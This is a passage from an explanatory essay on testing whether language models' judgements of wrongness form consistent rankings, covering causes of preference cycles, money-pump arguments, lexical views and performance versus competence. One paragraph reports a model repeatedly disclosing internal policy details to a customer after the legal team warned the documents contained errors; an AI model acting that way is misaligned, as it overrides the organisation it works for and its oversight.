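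This is some evidence that severity predicts a model's decisions, but the models answered "yes" so often that there was little room for severity to make a difference. The models also only said what they would do. The experiment didn't measure how wrong each model judged the crimes to be, so it can't show whether a model's own wrongness scale would predict its reports. To test that, an experimenter could first scale the crimes with paired comparisons, then have the model work as an assistant that comes across evidence of them and has a way to report it.

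## What violations show about a model's values

When a model's choices among three acts form a cycle, the cycle alone doesn't show what caused it. The cause determines whether the experimenter should collect more answers, change the prompt or give up on a single wrongness scale.

### Five causes of a cycle

| Cause | What the cycles look like | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | They come and go between repeats, mostly among acts the model finds about equally wrong | Collect more answers, or read the first-token probabilities |
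| Position or wording bias | They change when the acts swap places or the question changes its wording | Use both orders and several wordings |
| Several moral dimensions, weighed differently from pair to pair | They are firm and survive repeats, swaps and rewording | Vary one dimension at a time and predict where the choice flips |
| Several complete orderings | At least one of the three choices has a probability of two thirds or less | Look for cycles in which all three probabilities are higher |
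| True incoherence | They persist, but follow no rule that works for new acts | Fit rules to some acts and predict the choices among others |

Sampling noise is the easiest cause to rule out. If a model picks A over B with probability 0.55, B over C with 0.55 and A over C with 0.60, its true probabilities contain no cycle. But with 25 sampled answers per pair, the majority choices will still form a cycle about 15 per cent of the time. With 400 answers per pair, that rate falls below 0.1 per cent.

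A direct test for position bias is to put the same act in both positions. As *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out, an unbiased model should then give each label half the probability. If the first label gets 0.73 instead, the bias is 0.99 in log-odds.

The effect of wording has to be tested separately. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine models in charge of three simulated tasks. In one, the model detects a chemical leak and has to decide whether to intervene before a legal review. They wrote each case in five wordings and at five levels of severity, and ran each combination 100 times. To separate the effect of wording from sampling noise, they subtracted the variance that noise alone would produce, *p*(1 − *p*)/100, from the variance between wordings. For example, if a model intervenes in 20, 40, 50,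 60 and 80 per cent of runs, the variance between wordings is 0.05, and noise accounts for 0.0025 of it.

For eight of the nine models, rewording a case changed how often they chose an action by more than 50 percentage points at some level of severity. The largest change was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Libert and colleagues suggest that the models may have a stable policy that the wording obscures, or may have no policy apart from their responses to each wording. Averaging over more wordings can't settle which is true, because the average would become stable in either case. Building a separate ranking of acts from each wording would be more informative. If the rankings agree, there is an order that doesn't depend on the wording.

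Cycles can also come from a definite rule. Suppose a judge scores three acts for harm and deceit:

| | Harm | Deceit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

Suppose a judge calls the more harmful of two acts worse if their harm scores differ by at least 2 points, and otherwise calls the more deceitful one worse. Acts A, B and C have harm scores of 1, 2 and 3, and A is the most deceitful and C the least. The judge then calls A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Repeating the comparisons would not remove this cycle, but the rule can be tested by raising B's harm from 2 to 3, which should make the judge call B worse than A.

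A judge who draws one of several complete orderings each time can't produce such a firm cycle, because the three probabilities can't all exceed two thirds under the limits on mixtures described earlier. Weaker cycles are compatible with a mixture but don't prove one exists. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent evidence for the orderings they inferred, and suggest looking for some in the models' written reasoning. If one ordering puts betrayal first, for example, the runs that follow it should mention loyalty more often.

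An experimenter can infer true incoherence only by ruling out other explanations, and can never fully confirm it because a rule nobody has tried might explain the judgements. Ajayi and colleagues argue against noise as an explanation because it would spread evenly across topics, whereas their models had more trouble with religion and personal freedom than with saving lives. But noise affects judgements more when options are close in value, so an uneven spread doesn't rule it out.

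GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek shared a cycle among the mayor's speech, the insult and the general in both presentation orders. Even this cycle could come from the wording of the question, because Wasson and colleagues tried only one wording.

### Why coherence might matter

Wasson and colleagues imagine an AI system that has to choose one of three military targets. Attacking target A would make civilians watch soldiers die, attacking B would damage an ally's tanks, and attacking C would destroy a religious site. Suppose the system judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. If it compares two targets, drops the worse one and compares the other with the third, its choice depends on which pair it compares first. Starting with A and B leads to C, starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with A and C leads to B. Whoever sets the order of the comparisons can therefore choose the target.

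The money-pump argument turns this problem into a general objection to cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent prefers plan A to plan B, B to C, and C to A, because it judges the preferred plan less wrong each time. It starts with A and pays a small fee to switch to C, another to switch to B, and a third to return to A, which leaves it with its original plan and less money.

An agent that knows all the offers in advance could see this coming and refuse one of them. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore describes a version that works even with foresight. The agent again starts with A, and knows that it will get up to three offers. It can pay a fee to keep A, which ends the offers. If it refuses, it can switch to B for free, which also ends them. If it refuses again, it can switch to C for free. The agent reasons backwards:

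1. At the last offer, it would switch to C, because it prefers C to A.
2. At the second offer, it is therefore really choosing between B and C, so it would switch to B.
3. At the first offer, it is therefore really choosing between A minus the fee and B. If the fee is small enough, it pays.

The agent has paid for a plan that it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

One reply is that the agent could decide at the start to refuse every offer and stick to that decision. *Money Pump with Foresight* considers this strategy, called resolute choice, and also questions whether being exploitable proves that someone is irrational. A resolute agent escapes the pump, but at the last offer it has to keep A even though it prefers C. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects this solution on the principle that a choice should depend only on the options still available.

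Another reply is that keeping A for free and paying for A after turning down a free A are different outcomes, so the agent can rank them differently. But if we can always divide outcomes this finely, no series of choices would count as inconsistent. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other.

The argument also assumes that the agent acts on its preferences and will pay for them. A model that answers questions about wrongness may do neither. If the choice probabilities in its cycle are close to 0.5, an exploiter couldn't rely on it to accept the trades. Position bias may be a bigger practical risk, since an exploiter could steer a strongly biased model by choosing which option comes first.

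Ajayi and colleagues argue that a model must be coherent for us to trust it. If its choice in one situation doesn't help us predict its choice in a related one, we can't rely on it in untested situations. They add that trust also requires reasonable values, since a coherent model could still be cruel.

However, judgements can be predictable without following a single ranking. The judge who weighs harm and deceit has circular preferences, but anyone who knows the rule can predict every choice. A mixture of orderings is only partly predictable. We could know that 60 per cent of answers will favour one act, but Chawla and colleagues note that each user gets just one answer.

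Training models to be coherent also carries a risk. Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their measure as a reward in training, but Libert and colleagues advise against using theirs this way, because the easiest way to score well may be to follow rigid rules. In one of their tasks, a customer asks a financial company's assistant about its data policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always disclosed the details itself, whatever the severity. It sometimes did so even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. Its choices were very consistent, but it sometimes did not change them when it had good reason to.

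### When a cycle may be defensible

Some philosophers doubt that "worse than" is transitive. In *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, Carlson quotes an example from Stuart Rachels with 26 outcomes, A to Z. Outcome A is one year of excruciating agony. B is 100 years of slightly less intense pain, C is 10,000 years of slightly less intense pain still, and so on until Z, which is 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain. Each outcome seems worse than the one before, because the pain lasts 100 times as long and is only slightly milder, yet A seems worse than Z.

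In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) uses arguments of this kind to challenge transitivity. He contrasts two views of what makes outcomes good or bad. On the Internal Aspects View, an outcome's value depends only on the outcome itself, so each outcome can have a fixed score and outcomes can be ranked by score. On the Essentially Comparative View, its value can also depend on the alternative it is compared with. For example, duration might matter most when two pains are similar, and intensity when they are very different. This can produce cycles in the same way as the rule for harm and deceit.

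Anyone who wants to keep transitivity has to accept that Z is worse than A, or deny that every step makes things worse. A judge could be sure that some step is an exception but not know which. Suppose the judge has 25 complete rankings, each with the exception at a different step, and draws one at random for each question. Each step makes things worse in 24 of the 25 rankings, but A is worse than Z in all of them. The judge therefore calls the later outcome worse 96 per cent of the time at every step, and always calls A worse than Z. These choices contain a cycle, although every ranking is transitive.

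The experimenter could distinguish this judge from one who agrees with Temkin by repeatedly asking for a ranking of all 26 outcomes at once. The judge with 25 rankings should put the break in a different place each time. The experiment should use a new series of wrongs, because a language model may have read about the original.

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can also be "on a par", meaning neither is better but they aren't equally good. This could explain the earlier example of a judge who always calls stealing £110 worse than stealing £100, but is unsure whether either theft is worse than betraying a friend's secret. If the betrayal and the smaller theft were exactly equal, the larger theft would be worse than the betrayal. Such choices can violate strong transitivity without violating weak transitivity. Forcing a choice hides the difference between parity and equality,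 so the experimenter should vary the sum slightly and offer "neither is worse" as an answer.

A different defence of inconsistency applies to systems that serve many people. Wasson and colleagues report a proposal by Haas and others that widely used models should accommodate several sets of moral commitments instead of a single consistent one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that majority preferences can be circular with as few as three people, even if each person's ranking is consistent. A model with one ranking would then have to disagree with the majority about at least one pair of options.

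This justifies having several orderings, but not drawing one at random for each question. With a random draw, two people with the same values could get opposite advice, and so could one person who asks twice. The model would do better to use one ordering consistently with each user, or to explain how the orderings differ. An experimenter could test for this consistency by describing a user's values in the prompt and checking whether the model's choices form a single ranking. Few studies run similar tests. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models in *Beyond Verdicts*, and only 13 tested whether users can steer a model's moral outlook.

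### Wrongs that no number of lesser wrongs can equal

Some people think that no number of petty thefts could be as bad as a murder. This is an example of lexicality, which for bad things Knutsson defines as the view that some amount of one is worse than any amount of another. A review of Temkin's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example that severe psychosis in fifty people is worse than a slight cold in practically any number.

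Views on which no number of minor wrongs is worse than one grave wrong are transitive, but they don't fit an ordinary ratio scale on which wrongs add up. If a petty theft has a wrongness of 1 and a murder has a wrongness of 1,000,000, then 1,000,001 thefts are worse than the murder. Raising the value of the murder only raises the number of thefts required. Setting the theft to zero would mean it isn't wrong at all, and setting the murder to infinity would make two murders no worse than one.

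We can still give every combination of murders and thefts a score that puts it in the right order. For *m* murders and *n* thefts, one such score is

*m* + 1 − (1/2)^*n*

If a murder scores 1 and n thefts score 1 − (1/2)^n, then one theft scores 0.5, two score 0.75 and ten score 0.999, so the total never reaches the score of a murder. Replacing 1/2 with 1/3 gives exactly the same ranking, but a single theft now scores 0.67. A murder is twice as wrong as a theft under the first formula and 1.5 times as wrong under the second, so the ranking doesn't determine the ratio. A judge who ranks acts this way might still give stable ratios for single acts in magnitude estimation. However, those ratios wouldn't show how many thefts equal a murder, which is how Sellin and Wolfgang's index of delinquency used them.

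A common objection to lexical views is that people hold them only because they can't grasp large numbers. Vinding (2022) responds in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* that people also fail to grasp how bad extreme suffering is, which would bias them against lexical views. He adds that studies of scope neglect vary how many victims suffer the same harm, and don't test whether many small harms can outweigh a much worse one.

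An experimenter can at least check whether a language model ignores numbers. If the model judges 1,000 thefts worse than 100 but never judges any number of thefts worse than a murder, simple insensitivity to numbers is an unlikely explanation. The result still covers only the numbers tested.

The prompt should also specify that the thefts have no further consequences. Vinding points out that someone with a lexical view can consistently worry about huge numbers of apparently minor harms, because some may turn out to be severe. If one petty theft in a million leads to a death, two million thefts cause two deaths on average.

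### What a consistent ranking does not prove

Passing a test of transitivity can also mislead. No utility function can reproduce a cycle of choices over a fixed list of options. But we can fit one to any set of pairwise choices if we may treat "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" as different options, as in the reply to the money pump. Ajayi and colleagues cite Isaacs (2014), in *Duty and knowledge*, for the point that one can always fit a utility function to such choices, which is too strong unless options may be divided in this way.

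Even with a fixed list of acts, judgements can fit a scale by chance. A judge who tosses a coin for every pair will produce a consistent ranking of four acts 38 per cent of the time, and of five acts 12 per cent of the time. A consistent ranking of a larger set is unlikely to be luck, but it doesn't show what the ranking is based on.

Suppose a model always picks the longer description as the worse act. Its choices will be perfectly transitive because descriptions can be ordered by length. If the log-odds of picking the longer description also rise in proportion to the difference in length, the choices will fit a Bradley-Terry scale with meaningful intervals, but the scale would measure length rather than wrongness. A model could likewise judge acts by how familiar they are, or by how often they are condemned in the training data.

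An experimenter can test such explanations by changing the suspected feature while keeping the act the same. Adding harmless details makes a description longer, and moving a theft to an invented society makes it less familiar. To test for a learned convention, the experimenter can instead keep the familiar words and change the morally relevant facts. For example, if a model may have learned that lying is worse than gossip, the experimenter could have it compare a lie that hides a woman's address from a stalker with gossip that reveals it. If the model still judges the lie worse, it is probably following the convention. But people learn moral conventions too, so a model that has learned a ranking may still apply it with understanding.

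This problem reflects a wider distinction between performance and competence, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Chomsky's work on language. Moral performance means giving acceptable answers, while moral competence means giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. Wasson and colleagues argue that a consistent ranking is necessary but not sufficient for competence in weighing wrongs against each other.

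They are right that transitivity isn't sufficient, but it may not be necessary either. The judge who compares harm and deceit weighs two relevant considerations in every pair and still produces a cycle. On Temkin's view, a careful judge might choose in a cycle for good reasons. A cycle does rule out a single wrongness scale that fits all the choices.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly how models handle moral considerations, by assessing whether they can identify morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a coherent judgement and notice when information is missing. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, models generally did better than non-experts on standard scenarios, but several did significantly worse than people when the relevant features were mixed with irrelevant details. Standard scenarios may therefore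 make the task easier by pointing out what matters. The Moral Foundations Vignettes have the same limitation, since each describes a single wrong in one sentence.

These results come from models that newer ones have replaced. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. Its main evidence is how capable models respond when asked about moral problems, which is more informative about the quality of their answers than about what produces them.

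A wrongness scale can help show what a model values if the experimenter changes one morally relevant fact at a time. Suppose a man reads his partner's diary, and the experimenter adds that she gave him permission. The act's scale value should fall by about the same amount whether the model compares it with a theft, a lie or an insult. Adding an irrelevant detail of the same length instead should leave the value unchanged. A model that ranks acts by the length of their descriptions would fail this test, even if its ranking were consistent.
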